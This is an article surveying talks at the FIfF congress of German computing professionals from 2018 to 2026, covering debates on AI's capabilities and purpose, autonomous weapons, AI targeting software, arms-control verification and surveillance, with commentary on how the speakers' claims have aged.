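# Talks on AI, autonomous weapons and surveillance at the FIfF congress

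## The congress, its organiser and its recordings

The Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF, roughly "Forum of Computing Professionals for Peace and Social Responsibility") is a German association founded in 1984. It holds an annual congress, mostly in German. AI was the main theme in 2019, but talks on AI, autonomous weapons or state surveillance also appear in years with different themes. Videos of many talks are online, and FIfF publishes many in written form in its quarterly journal, *FIfF-Kommunikation*.

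### Origins and aims

FIfF's founders met in Bonn on 2 June 1984. Two days later the Frankfurter Rundschau, a national daily, reported their aims in a passage that opens FIfF-Kommunikation's anniversary issue, *40 Jahre FIfF* (2024). The founders wanted to inform the public about the links between state programmes for information technology and the arms industry's use of the results, sharpen their profession's sense of responsibility, and work out alternatives to military research. They also wanted computing people to face their part in automation and in the jobs it destroyed.

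The worry about military computing was concrete at the time. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a computer's missile alarm to be false and so may have prevented a nuclear war. Stefan Hügel still refers to Petrov in a letter to members in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Digitaler Humanismus für eine techno-öko-soziale Transformation der Weltgesellschaft* (2026). In *FIfF-Jahresrückblick 2026*, an entry in the latest congress schedule, Hügel and Rehak (2026) introduce themselves as FIfF's chair and co-chair. Hügel has been chair since 2009, and Rainer Rehak is a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin.

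Surveillance became a theme alongside the military one. FIfF-Kommunikation (2020) includes a press release in which FIfF and other groups demanded a ban on automated face recognition after the interior ministry proposed using the technology at railway stations and airports.

The fullest recent statement of what FIfF wants is a memorandum that members discussed at the 2024 congress and published afterwards, with the text in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Nachhaltigkeit in der IT* (2025). It has six demands:

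- international control of all weapons that rely on information technology, with far-reaching disarmament as the goal
- a ban on offensive cyberweapons
- a ban on lethal drones and autonomous weapons
- a halt to the further development of military systems for reconnaissance, surveillance and decision support
- a moratorium on AI in military systems
- the classification of "targeted" killing with AI support as a war crime

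The fourth demand is the broadest, because it covers systems that an army could use purely for defence. Some people close to FIfF put things differently. According to the summary in FIfF-Kommunikation, Christiane Floyd, FIfF's founding chair, said at the same congress that one of today's tasks is to combine a capacity for defence with an orientation towards peace. Hügel, opening the next congress in Vienna, allowed that "perhaps" Germany needs an army to defend it. Neither remark contradicts the memorandum outright, but it is hard to see how a country could maintain a modern defence while halting work on reconnaissance.

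### Cyberpeace

FIfF calls its aim of a world without cyberwar or the digitalisation of war "Cyberpeace". Hans-Jörg Kreowski, a computer scientist in Bremen, looks after the journal's regular column of the same name. The column's broad subtitle refers to peace, freedom and a world worth living in.

In FIfF-Kommunikation, Kreowski classed two texts under Cyberpeace: a declaration defending civil clauses, the rules by which German universities refuse military research, and a position paper against targeted killing with software such as Lavender, an Israeli system that proposes people as targets. He also saw a strong link to Cyberpeace in the journal's issue on the 2023 congress, *Perspektiven, Zukunftsvisionen, Chancen, Utopien* (2024). In that issue, Sylvia Johnigk argues that nobody should be allowed to keep zero-day vulnerabilities (software flaws still unknown to the maker) secret, and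 Kai Nothdurft calls for stronger rules on reporting such flaws responsibly. Cyberpeace work also includes art. In *Aesthetic approaches to cyber peace work*, Reutelsterz, Kühr and colleagues (2024) ask how civil society can regain control over the interpretation of technical images.

The term covers university policy, IT security, targeting software and art. It works well enough as a slogan, but it is too loose to be a proposal that a government could accept or reject. The memorandum is better for that purpose because it at least defines one of its terms. It defines an offensive cyberweapon as malware whose use physically destroys or technically disables systems, especially vital ones. Under this definition, the ban would not cover a spying program that leaves its target running, although the memorandum lists espionage among the purposes of cyberwar.

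### How the congress works

The congress's official name is FIfF-Konferenz. FIfF usually shortens it to FIfFKon and adds the year, as in FIfFKon19, and members also call it the Jahrestagung (annual meeting). The 2026 congress is instead named FIfFKon42. The CCC Event Blog's announcement, *FIfFKon42* (2026), mentions 42 years since FIfF's founding, so the number refers to years rather than congresses. It may also match the number of congresses, since Erb and Vosseberg's *40. FIfF-Jahrestagung vom 25.-27.10.2024* invited people to the fortieth annual meeting, which would make the 2026 meeting the forty-second.

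A volunteer team organises each congress, normally with a local university or institute as host. According to Kreowski (2019), in *#FIfFKon19*, about ten people first met in June 2018, some seventeen months before the 2019 congress in Bremen. The team met monthly from January 2019 and grew to almost twenty.

Kreowski counted about 150 participants on the Friday and Saturday and 120 on the Sunday. This is probably high for a FIfF congress, because the organisers had aimed for just over 100 and Kreowski called the turnout unexpectedly good. The 2025 congress in Vienna, the first outside Germany, drew 59 people in person and four online, as its host Wolfgang Hofkirchner reports in FIfF-Kommunikation. Because the meetings are small, any influence the talks have must come mostly through video and print.

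The Bremen programme included talks for everyone, an interactive theatre performance, and working groups on narrower subjects such as drone warfare, health data, civil clauses and surveillance capitalism. FIfF regularly awards the Weizenbaum-Studienpreis at the congress for outstanding theses on computing and society. The prize is named after Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and later became a critic of his field. In 2019 the first prize went to Thomas Gruber for a study of how mathematics and computing research at civilian German universities contributes to modern warfare. FIfF usually holds its members' assembly on the congress weekend.

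The 2026 organisers tried a looser format, seating people as in a coffee house in a Berlin theatre with a 1920s atmosphere and asking them to discuss the speakers' theses in small groups.

The partners in 2019 were numerous and more varied than one might expect of a peace group. In *Künstliche Intelligenz als Wunderland*, Ahlmann, Kreowski and colleagues (2020) thank the University of Bremen for the rooms and several of its computing groups for support. They also thank the Chaos Computer Club (CCC, a German hackers' association), the digital rights group Digitalcourage, AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decisions, and the Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI), which documents militarisation in Germany. The Gesellschaft für Informatik, the main professional body for computing in Germany, took part through two of its divisions, including the one for AI. Trade unions and a handful of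 software companies also helped. In Vienna the partner was the Institute for a Global Sustainable Information Society (GSIS), which Hofkirchner directs.

The congress is not a neutral forum, and its organisers do not claim that it is. Ahlmann and colleagues called the 2019 meeting a necessary dissenting voice in a year when, in their view, dozens of publicly promoted events on AI had dwelt almost entirely on the benefits, though they did not want to disparage AI as a whole. That is a fair reason to hold such a congress, but it also means that usually nobody who builds or buys a weapon or a police program has challenged a speaker's claims there about what it does. Those claims therefore need to be checked against evidence from elsewhere.

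### The years and the speakers

The journal is the main source for the 2018 congress. FIfF-Kommunikation (2019) contains a transcript of a panel on AI policy with Aljoscha Burchardt, then an expert member of the German parliament's commission on AI, and an article on the history and purposes of arms control. The 2019 congress is much better documented. It had one block of talks on the military and civilian counter-positions and another on politics and surveillance. Speakers included Elke Schwarz on Silicon Valley's turn to war and Matthias Monroy on drones over Europe's seas.

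After that, most of the relevant talks were part of programmes on other themes. A congress at the Archenhold observatory in Berlin, documented in FIfF-Kommunikation (2023), looked for practical steps towards a peaceful world. The next one took place at Ostkreuz in Berlin in November 2023, according to FIfF-Kommunikation (2024). The 2024 theme was sustainable computing, but the call for talks included "sustainability versus armament", and Kreowski, Aaron Lye and Margita Zallmann contributed a piece on Cyberpeace. The Vienna congress dealt with digital humanism, the idea that human values and democratic principles should steer technology, and one of its three blocks of talks was about war. The 2026 theme was the polycrisis, meaning several crises that make one another worse. In *FIfF-Jahresrückblick 2026*, a 30-minute recording, Rehak (2026) and Hügel look back on the association's year. Rehak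 was also scheduled for a talk on the advantages of small AI systems and for a "Cyberpeace slam".

| Year | Place and date | Motto or theme | Speakers and authors | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | *Gestaltungsfreiheiten und Machtmuster soziotechnischer Systeme* (freedom of design and patterns of power in sociotechnical systems) | Aljoscha Burchardt | Print: panel transcript and arms-control article, issue 2/2019 |
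| 2019 | Bremen, 22–24 November | *Künstliche Intelligenz als Wunderland* (AI as wonderland) | Elke Schwarz, Matthias Monroy, the collective Capulcu, Marit Hansen, Rainer Rehak | Video of all talks; print in issue 1/2020, except Rehak's talk, which the editors held over for the next issue |
| 2022 | Berlin, Archenhold observatory | Paths to a peaceful world (theme) | – | Print: issue 1/2023 |
| 2023 | Berlin, Ostkreuz, 3–5 November | *Perspektiven, Zukunftsvisionen, Chancen, Utopien* (perspectives, visions of the future, opportunities, utopias) | Christian Heck, Sylvia Johnigk, Kai Nothdurft, Daniel Guagnin | Print: issue 1/2024 |
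| 2024 | Bremerhaven, 25–27 October | *Nachhaltigkeit in der IT* (sustainability in IT) | Hans-Jörg Kreowski, Aaron Lye, Margita Zallmann | Print: issue 1/2025 |
| 2025 | Vienna, 21–23 November | *Digitaler Humanismus für eine techno-öko-soziale Transformation der Weltgesellschaft* (digital humanism for a techno-eco-social transformation of world society) | Julia Neidhardt, Sarah Spiekermann-Hoff, Arndt Niebisch, Andreas Buderus | Video; print in issue 1/2026 |
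| 2026 | Berlin, Theater im Delphi, 30 October – 1 November | *Keine Panik! Resilienz in der Polykrise* (Don't panic! Resilience in the polycrisis) | Rainer Rehak, Stefan Hügel | Video of the annual review; schedule entries for Rehak's other sessions |

A dash marks an unconfirmed detail. Where the last column lists only print, a recording may still exist. The table has no rows for 2014 to 2017, 2020 and 2021. If 2024 was the fortieth annual meeting, FIfF very probably met in those years too, so the missing rows don't mean there were no talks on war or policing. The year 2022 in the third row is inferred, because the journal usually devotes its first issue of the year to the previous year's congress.

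### Finding a talk

The best place to start looking for recordings is media.ccc.de, the CCC's free video archive, which lists them by year under "browse", "conferences" and "fiffkon". The folder for the latest congress is labelled fiffkon26, so a search for "FIfFKon42" may return nothing. The page for Rehak and Hügel's review has a downloadable MP4 file, an audio version and a link to the schedule entry. Clicking a speaker's name searches for that person, which is the quickest way to find their talks at other events. The review's recording is licensed under Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, so anyone can copy and reuse it with credit.

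The 2019 talks are also in Mobile Lecture, the University of Bremen's lecture archive, under the winter semester 2019/2020, and the 2019 congress website links to them. The congress had its own video team of eight, which worked with equipment from the university's media unit. The Vienna videos are on YouTube. The page that GSIS set up for the congress links to them, as do the notes to Hofkirchner's editorial in the journal.

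The journal's first issue of the year (March) normally covers the previous year's congress, so the printed talks from 2026 should appear in March 2027. Some may appear in the second issue, as the 2018 panel and Rehak's 2019 talk did. FIfF's website has whole issues and, for some of them, single articles. The printed reports are the source to look for on the Bremen working groups, since Ahlmann and colleagues promise video only for the talks. The issue containing those reports lacks only the one from the group on drone warfare.

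The printed version of a talk can differ from the recording. The text of the 2018 panel is a transcript, so it stays close to what people said. Neidhardt describes the printed piece as "based on" the Vienna talk, and an author can add sources or soften claims when writing up a talk. A quotation from the journal is therefore good evidence of a speaker's considered position, but weaker evidence of what the speaker said at the event. A schedule entry is weaker still because it was written beforehand.

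Readers who don't know German can understand little of the original material. Reutelsterz and colleagues provide an English abstract. Two of the theses that won the student prize in 2024 have English titles: Thea Riebe's *Technology Assessment of Dual-use ICTs*, on technology with both civilian and military uses, and Thomas Reinhold's *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace*. Machine translation is the practical option for everything else, and the printed version is easier to translate this way. The 2026 recording has only a German soundtrack for download.

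## What AI can do and what it should be used for

At the 2018 and 2019 congresses, most speakers treated AI as a useful but narrow set of techniques surrounded by a lot of exaggeration. By 2026, the two main talks on AI in general focused on its consequences and no longer disputed its abilities. Speakers' claims about money, power and purpose changed much less over those eight years, and most of them have held up better than the claims about what AI could do.

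### The 2018 panel

In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Burchardt, Kurz and Ullrich (2019) discussed whom AI benefits and what companies and states do with it. Aljoscha Burchardt worked on language technology at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), and Karen Ullrich was a doctoral student in machine learning in Amsterdam. Constanze Kurz, a computer scientist and CCC spokesperson who also gave a keynote in 2026, moderated the discussion but also argued a good deal herself.

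Burchardt illustrated AI's limits with examples from research. His group was trying to raise the precision of software that finds proper names in texts, perhaps from 70% to 80%, which required student assistants to label 80,000 documents. Colleagues in robotics were working on a robot that could hand a person an object without dropping it. He considered all this very far from the killer robots and surveillance states that people imagined. He also suspected that machine learning, which needs large amounts of data, was tackling the easiest problems. He thought Germany could respond with systems that needed less data, were more transparent and relied more on built-in knowledge, though he admitted that this might sound naive.

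Ullrich said machines could already imitate some human perception. Speech recognition worked, and companies could save a lot of money by getting rid of call centres. She thought more automation of this kind would come soon. But she said a robot arm could only just build a tower of blocks, and the great promise of AI in medicine was still unfulfilled.

Ullrich was most worried about who controlled the technology. She said that industry had invested in AI very quickly since 2012 and gained power through it, in a contest for talent, patents and knowledge. The big players were American companies and China, and she asked how to find a middle way between giving all the power to a state and giving it to Google and Facebook. She proposed public funding and secure jobs. She said working conditions at her university were close to catastrophic, and companies paid her colleagues five to ten times as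 much. Burchardt agreed about the pay and said he would like education and research to have a budget similar to the one for arms.

The panel disagreed about fear of AI. Burchardt thought that Germans lacked a positive vision of technology, and compared their idea of AI to genetically modified maize that blows everywhere once sown. Ullrich considered some of the fear justified, because nobody had settled who is liable when a system fails or who owns a model trained on other people's data. Kurz pointed out that a German law on self-driving cars had already put liability on the driver, which she saw as a decision in favour of the car industry.

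They were harsher about politicians. The day before, Burchardt had attended the first session of the parliamentary commission on AI, which had 19 experts and 19 members of parliament. He said politicians hoped AI would put Germany back on top after the country had slept through thirty years of digitalisation. He likened this to the East German slogan of overtaking without catching up. Kurz had read the government's paper on AI from the research and economics ministries. She thought it reflected a fear of falling behind and dealt mainly with funding, with nothing on discrimination or on decisions made without people's knowledge.

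Burchardt defended the commission's closed sessions, partly because they let him speak without his boss watching. He said that nobody sits in when Coca-Cola plans its marketing, but Kurz doubted that parliament was comparable to Coca-Cola. When she asked whether the commission would discuss military research, he couldn't say. The DFKI had resolved not to do research for combat, but he thought researchers still had to know what others were building and how to defend against it.

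Kurz's closing remarks in the transcript complicate the call for more public funding. She said European universities depended on outside money, much of it from American technology companies, so research policy alone could not be the answer.

### The wonderland of 2019

The theme of the next congress was exaggeration. In the call for participation, FIfF (2019) traced AI back to the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, noted that its main methods, such as neural networks, were mostly decades old, and attributed its recent successes to faster computers and larger memories. FIfF also criticised inflated expectations, an arms spiral, fantasies of world domination, and AI proponents who promoted a "superintelligence" that would surpass human intelligence altogether. It concluded that it was urgent to separate what was possible and desirable from the fairy-tale, the fantastic and the frightening.

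That is a sensible aim, but the call gave no test for telling them apart. None of the ten talks it announced has superintelligence in its title. The congress is therefore unlikely to have shown that superintelligence is a fairy tale, and seems mostly to have assumed it.

Ahlmann and colleagues, whose editorial presented the congress as a dissenting voice, were more careful. They called AI's scientific successes undeniable and said only that it was far from certain all the hopes would be fulfilled. They also suggested that the race between countries might be imaginary, but noted that governments were spending as though it were real, with Germany having set aside 3 billion euros over seven years and China apparently planning to spend 150 billion.

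In his printed welcome speech, *FIfF-Konferenz 2019*, Hügel said that machines had long surpassed people at chess and Go, but that people were still far superior on many other questions. He doubted that machine intelligence comparable to human intelligence was possible at all, and added that AI cannot overcome the theoretical limits of computability. The last claim is true but has little bearing on practical work, because a program that can't solve an uncomputable problem may still write a good report.

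Hügel also rejected the idea of machine ethics, arguing that a machine always acts as its programmer specifies. This is hard to reconcile with his warning in the same speech that learning systems pick up and amplify prejudices from their data, since no programmer specifies those prejudices. His conclusion that people must stay responsible does not depend on this premise, but it is harder to apply without it. He asked whether the programmer, designer, technician, engineer or company management is responsible for an autonomous system's mistake, and left the question open.

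According to its subtitle, Rainer Rehak's talk *Folgenreiche Verführung* (roughly "a seduction with consequences") was a critique of the terms "autonomous" and "intelligent" systems. The call gives only the title, so the likely argument has to be inferred from Rehak's other writing on the subject. Rehak (2016), in *Die Macht der Vermenschlichung und die Ohnmacht der Begriffe*, adapted Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. In Rehak's version, people soon take a technology for human-like if they describe it in human terms often enough. Rehak (2021), in *The Language Labyrinth*, started from Clarke again to criticize the vocabulary of the AI debate.

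The criticism is most useful on responsibility, because a company can more easily blame a machine that everyone calls autonomous. It is a weak guide to what AI can do. It is fair to ask whether "understands" is the right word for what a program does with a contract, but a lawyer can't tell from the answer whether the program will find the faulty clause.

### Who produces AI, and for what

In a talk printed in FIfF-Kommunikation, Christoph Marischka, a political scientist at the IMI, and the journalist Dominik Wetzel examined Cyber Valley, a research campus in Tübingen, rather than what AI can do. The state government launched the campus at the end of 2016 and promised more than 100 million euros. Bosch, Amazon and several car makers joined, and each company had to pay between 1.25 and 2 million euros into a research fund.

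Marischka and Wetzel began with papers by the consultancy Roland Berger, which they read as a blueprint for such places. Roland Berger argues that AI will soon bring disruptive innovations, that whoever fails to get there first will suffer, and that governments must therefore build dense "ecosystems" for start-ups, which are essential to getting there. Marischka and Wetzel thought that politicians and journalists repeated this reasoning but left out that in practice it meant good conditions for venture capital. They called an AI ecosystem first and foremost a theme park for venture capital. In a brochure on Vienna, Roland Berger recommended making investments in start-ups fully tax-deductible and half of the returns tax-free.

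They then described the research as experimental but not really scientific. Its backers expected innovation to appear more or less by itself once enough clever people, data, capital and computing power were in one place. The purpose of the innovation, beyond sales and international standing, seemed not to matter.

The evidence for this is uneven. A brochure about Vienna can't prove what the founders of Cyber Valley wanted, and the account is clearly sympathetic to the protesters, who occupied a lecture hall in December 2018. The strongest evidence comes from the town council. When Bosch wanted municipal land, the Left group asked for a lease instead of a sale, a ban on military research, collectively agreed wages and half of the flats for people entitled to subsidised housing. According to the local newspaper, the mayor replied that such terms would end the project at once. At least in this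 case, the town had little say over what it would get in return for its land.

Another talk in the same issue suggests that company promises were no substitute for such conditions. By October 2019, Veronika Thiel had collected for AlgorithmWatch 109 ethical guidelines for algorithms from 95 organisations. She judged that 32 of them should have some means of enforcement, and found a clear one in three guidelines and a partial one in four guidelines. She attributed this to profit still coming far ahead of ethics. She suggested that software that can seriously affect people's lives be regulated in the way medical products are.

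### How the early claims have aged

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is a good test of the early scepticism because it measures finished work. It counts how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

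By this measure, Hügel's remark that people were far superior on many questions was right in 2019 and still right almost six years later, but it went out of date over the next thirteen months. The best model still falls short on more than half of the projects, but nobody can now assume that it will fail at a given one. The sceptics described the AI of their day quite well but were wrong to treat that description as a guide to future AI.

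Claims about what AI cannot do in principle held up less well. A working group of about 20 people discussed the future of work at the 2019 congress. According to its report in FIfF-Kommunikation, the group expected new jobs to appear, partly because it believed that creativity, imagination and intelligence could not be produced artificially. This argument was meant to show that jobs such as the designer's were safe, but it no longer does so if a machine can complete a design commission, even if the machine isn't creative.

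Burchardt also guessed poorly about the low-hanging fruit. Large language models came from the data-intensive approach that he hoped Germany could do without, and they can pick names out of a text when given a written instruction, without 80,000 newly labelled documents. Ullrich did better on automation, but the index covers only work that people can do remotely, so it can't test what she said about robots.

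Marischka and Wetzel mocked the belief that bringing together enough people, data, capital and computing power would produce breakthroughs. For making AI more capable, that belief has held up well. They also complained that nobody had decided what the breakthroughs were for. This complaint does not depend on the approach failing, and it matters more now that the approach has worked.

The same goes for Ullrich's question about power, since the model that scored 41.3% comes from an American company, and for the working group's demand for a normal working week of about 25 hours, which makes more sense the more work machines can do. Better AI removes one easy objection to these claims, that AI is too weak to worry about, but it does not prove any of them right.

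One argument from 2019 combined a question about what AI can do with one about its purpose. Hügel quoted Maja Göpel, then secretary-general of a government advisory council on environmental change, who asked why people build energy-intensive machines that still lag behind what humans can already do. In many fields, machines no longer lag behind. Göpel also asked what people want to achieve in addition to what they can already do, instead of replacing themselves. That question needs an answer whether or not machines lag behind humans.

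### Floyd and Rehak in 2026

The 2026 keynote, *Wohin, Künstliche Intelligenz?* (Floyd, 2026), was mainly about the purpose of AI. In the abstract, Floyd described a contradictory situation in which more and more people are fascinated by AI's admirable achievements, while alarming reports pile up about human skills, responsibility, new forms of domination, resource use and the threat from "quasi-autonomous" systems. Many people feel powerless as a result. Floyd urged computing professionals to explain the technology to outsiders and to develop criteria for its use.

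Floyd insisted that conventional "small" AI systems differ fundamentally from large language models, which were the subject of her talk. The distinction matters because people often mistakenly defend chatbots by pointing to a useful medical classifier, or condemn the classifier because of the chatbots.

Floyd calls for human-centred AI, meaning that human needs and living conditions should decide what AI is built and used for. She sees humans as part of an environment they share with all living beings. In her view, AI should help to preserve the foundations of life and widen people's possibilities. She therefore asks what AI can do, but above all what we want to use it for and where we set limits. Hügel asked much the same in 2019, when he followed "What can AI do?" with "What should AI do?". Floyd's question about limits goes further, because one possible answer is that people should not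 use a system even though it works.

Floyd acknowledged that human-centred AI has only begun to take shape in philosophy, social science and politics, and that someone still has to turn it into a way of developing systems. She wanted to renew the human-centred system development of the 1980s and 1990s, which tried to fit software sensibly into work and communication. That tradition dealt with particular workplaces, where developers could ask the people concerned. A general-purpose model has no single workplace, and the "we" in Floyd's questions includes people who want opposite things from it. Without a procedure for deciding between them, human-centred AI could easily become another principle that nobody enforces, like those Thiel collected.

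The next morning Rehak offered a more definite criterion, size. In the abstract of *Small AI*, Rehak (2026) argued that the core problem of IT systems, including AI, is their size and complexity, and called the trend towards ever bigger models fatal. Smaller models need less computing power to train and use, so they have a smaller ecological footprint. Rehak also extended smallness to politics, knowledge and culture, and drew on the economist E. F. Schumacher's "small is beautiful" to describe computing that could do without economic growth.

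Floyd uses "small" for conventional systems as opposed to large language models, whereas Rehak's criterion would also favour a compact language model over a bigger one. Such a model would save energy but could still invent facts or weaken its users' skills. The ecological argument is the easiest to check. It holds for any single model, though the total footprint also depends on how many models people run and how often. The political argument needs more support, because a police force can run a small model on its own computers, where no outside provider can see how it is used, and that may make the model harder to control.

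## Autonomous weapons and AI in war

The congress talks on war cover both weapons that attack without waiting for a person and software that suggests to a person whom to attack. People easily confuse the two, but the difference matters in law because a ban on the weapons might not cover the software.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross describes an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it (Fersen, 2026, *Genfer Killerroboter-Konferenz*). It includes some equipment that has long been in use, such as air defences and the systems tanks use to shoot down incoming projectiles. Many of these follow simple fixed rules and need no AI. The Red Cross warns that the longer such a weapon operates and the wider the area it covers, the harder it becomes to predict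 whom it will hit.

A remotely piloted drone isn't autonomous in this sense, because a person chooses the target and fires. AI target selection software proposes people or places to attack, but a human formally approves the targets and people still do the firing. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, therefore calls Israel's Lavender a data processing system and "not an autonomous weapon", although it sees the same loss of meaningful human control in Lavender as in autonomous weapons.

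Some weapons can be autonomous or not, depending on their settings. Lück (2019), in *Künstliche Intelligenz in Waffensystemen als Herausforderung für die Rüstungskontrolle*, gives the example of the Super aEgis II, a gun turret that can find, track and fire at targets by itself. Customers worried that it would make mistakes, so users can adjust how much it does alone. Lück describes these settings with the usual loop terms. A human "in the loop" orders the attack, a human "on the loop" watches and can stop it, and when the human is "out of the loop" nobody can step in.

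### Kreowski's objection to the word

Kreowski (2018), in *Wie autonom sind sogenannte autonome Waffensysteme*, objected to the word "autonomous". He gave this talk at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, not at the congress, and the slides only outline his argument. He argued that the mechanisms that make people and animals autonomous remain largely unexplained, whereas engineers build a machine's autonomy on purpose and within the limits of what an algorithm can do. Any similarity may be only in outward behaviour. Kreowski thought many developers, and even more propagandists, ignored this difference or deliberately blurred it.

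This is a good objection to the label, but it doesn't affect the definition. A weapon can select and attack targets without further intervention whether or not it has reason or a will, and a treaty can regulate it without settling what autonomy is.

Kreowski mainly criticized the roboticist Ron Arkin, who considers machine ethics possible and desirable. Arkin argues that robots don't panic and that an artificial conscience could let them assess an order and refuse it. Kreowski answered that ethics can't be computed and that the Geneva Conventions are legal texts open to more than one reading. He added that almost all planning and decision problems are NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a fast way to solve them exactly. He concluded that autonomous weapons would probably kill "heuristically", by approximation.

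Kreowski's point about NP-hardness applies equally to frightened young soldiers, who also decide by approximation, and Arkin claims that a robot might do so less badly. Another of Kreowski's points is harder to answer. He said that an autonomous weapon still involves human intervention, but at an earlier stage, where people control it much less. Programmers have to decide about situations they will never see. Somebody still makes the decision, and Kreowski concluded that developers and users of such weapons risk prosecution as war criminals.

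### Why inspectors can't count software

The article on arms control in the journal's documentation of the 2018 congress is a much-shortened master's thesis by Nico Lück, which won FIfF's student prize that year. Lück goes through the features of a weapon that arms control normally uses and argues that AI defeats each of them:

- Inspectors recognise and count military vehicles by their appearance. Software has none.
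- Treaties ban anti-personnel mines because of how they work, since a mine can't distinguish a soldier from a civilian. A neural network gives no reasons for its results, and code that inspectors extract from a weapon would be in machine language, which is difficult or impossible to turn back into readable source code.
- The nuclear test ban treaty prohibits a visible capability, the explosion. The owner of a software capability can delete it before an inspection and restore it afterwards with an update.
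- States have limited missiles instead of the warheads on them. The same AI could steer many kinds of drone or robot, so a limit on one carrier would only move the software to another.

That leaves development and use. For development, Lück suggests preventive arms control, for example an international register of military research that would reveal risks early. For use, he takes up the physicist Jürgen Altmann's idea of a "Glass Box", in which every weapon would log all its actions and decisions. The state that owns the weapon would keep the log, but an international organisation would store the log's hash, a short checksum that would no longer match if anyone altered the log. After a suspected crime, investigators could request the log and check it against the hash.

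The Glass Box is clever because it requires states to give up very little secrecy. However, the checksum can show only that nobody changed the log after the hash was deposited, not that the log was complete, that every weapon had a box, or that the state will hand anything over. Lück admits that such concepts are at an early stage.

Lück goes too far in claiming that the debate about a ban is pointless because anyone can add autonomy to a weapon later. He himself traces modern arms control to the nineteenth-century rules on prisoners, the wounded and civilians. Those rules forbid certain conduct, and inspecting weapons cannot show whether people follow them. A ban on using autonomous weapons against people could work the same way, though violations would also mostly be discovered afterwards.

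The prize jury had doubts about another part of the thesis, where Lück proposed using AI to help verify disarmament. The jury replied that knowing a method doesn't give anyone control over its results, and that the results of learning systems are inherently unpredictable and unreproducible. "Unreproducible" is too strong, since inspectors can usually reproduce a result by freezing the trained model and running it again on the same input. The worry about unpredictability is sounder, because a frozen model can still fail on a satellite image unlike any in its training data.

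Lück's second argument is that human slowness can be a good thing. Arms control has often tried to slow people down, for instance by requiring warheads to be stored apart from missiles. The delay gives people time to check a machine's alarm, as Petrov did in 1983, to talk to the enemy, and to consider whether an attack is right. Lück compares autonomous weapons to the trading programs that drove each other's sales faster than people could intervene in the "flash crash" of 2010. Two drones that clash and call in other networked weapons could start a battle before anyone understood what was happening.

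### Schwarz on control, and the civilian alternative

In *Silicon Valley zieht in den Krieg*, the printed version of her 2019 talk, Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, looked at the same speed from the operator's side (Schwarz, 2020). Her main example is Project Maven, which the US defence department started in 2017 to analyse the enormous amount of data that drones collect. Machine learning picks out possible targets, and a person then decides whether to use force. Schwarz gathered from remarks by General Shanahan that a person might not always make that decision, because the United States was favouring projects that combine automatic target recognition with autonomous weapons. Shanahan promised that this combination would be faster, more efficient and more effective.

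Schwarz doubted that a human in the loop would help much. To act responsibly, a person needs some freedom, enough knowledge to foresee the consequences, and time to think. An operator who doesn't know what data a system was trained on can't judge its output, and a few seconds isn't enough time to try. Psychologists have found that people working with machines tend to suppress doubts and stop looking for other evidence. Even someone whose only job is to supervise the machine can lose track of what is going on.

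She illustrated this with the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The car failed to classify the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, and the driver, who should have intervened, was watching a video. Schwarz wrote that nobody was really to blame and that a "moral vacuum" appeared. But her own account suggests otherwise, because the car had a built-in delay before braking, to avoid too many false stops, and somebody at the company must have approved it. That approval is the earlier human intervention Kreowski described, so the problem seems to be mainly that the people responsible are hard to reach.

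Schwarz's deeper worry is moral atrophy. She thinks that moral judgement needs practice, and that people who hand it over to machines will get worse at it. She drew on the philosopher Günther Anders, who in 1956 mocked the idea of an electronic conscience that takes over responsibility while people wash their hands of it. If ethics becomes a calculation, an army can count the civilian deaths it will accept for a target, but trauma and other harms that are hard to measure are left out. The claim that moral judgement will weaken is plausible, though she offers little evidence from soldiers beyond one remark by a former sniper.

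Schwarz also called military AI primitive and expected it to stay so for a long time. She said it could recognise a chair or a cat, but not who was surrendering. Other similar forecasts from 2019 have proved inaccurate. But her point about control doesn't depend on her forecast, and it may get stronger as the systems improve, because operators have more reason to trust a system that is usually right.

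Despite its title, the printed text contains almost nothing about technology companies. Kreowski discussed them more directly six years later. According to the summary in FIfF-Kommunikation (2025), he asked whether the military-industrial complex was re-forming under the influence of American technology and AI companies, and warned that generative AI increases the danger of war because it promises superiority over the enemy.

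The Bremen congress also had a working group on civil clauses, which looked for ways to keep research and work civilian. Kreowski's 2018 slides point to a limit of such clauses. He cited a 2015 collection on autonomous systems by authors from the military, business and science. Its editors advised armed forces to draw on civilian developments instead of building their own in secret laboratories, because the civilian sector was faster, cheaper and more innovative. Even if a civil clause stops a university from taking a weapons contract, an army can still use image recognition that the university published for another purpose.

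### The Cyberpeace-Slam and the decision in Geneva

On 30 October 2026, the congress held a "Cyberpeace-Slam" of three seven-minute talks and about half an hour of discussion. Zallmann and Kreowski moderated it, and the recording lasts 59 minutes (Zallmann 2026, *Cyberpeace-Slam*). Marieke Petersen and Wiebke Dönnebrink spoke about German criminal law, under which police may come to the homes of people who report security flaws. Jennifer Menninger and Rainer Rehak gave the other two talks, which were about war, and their abstracts outline each argument.

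In an abstract printed in FIfFKon's *Cyberpeace-Slam* (2026), Menninger wrote that states had a chance that year to begin negotiating a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Menninger asked which positions were blocking progress and how to build political pressure.

The chance was real, and the forum for it was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states. A week before the slam, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. When Kreowski spoke in 2018, only 26 countries supported a ban. By November 2026, nearly 100 wanted negotiations on a binding one, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

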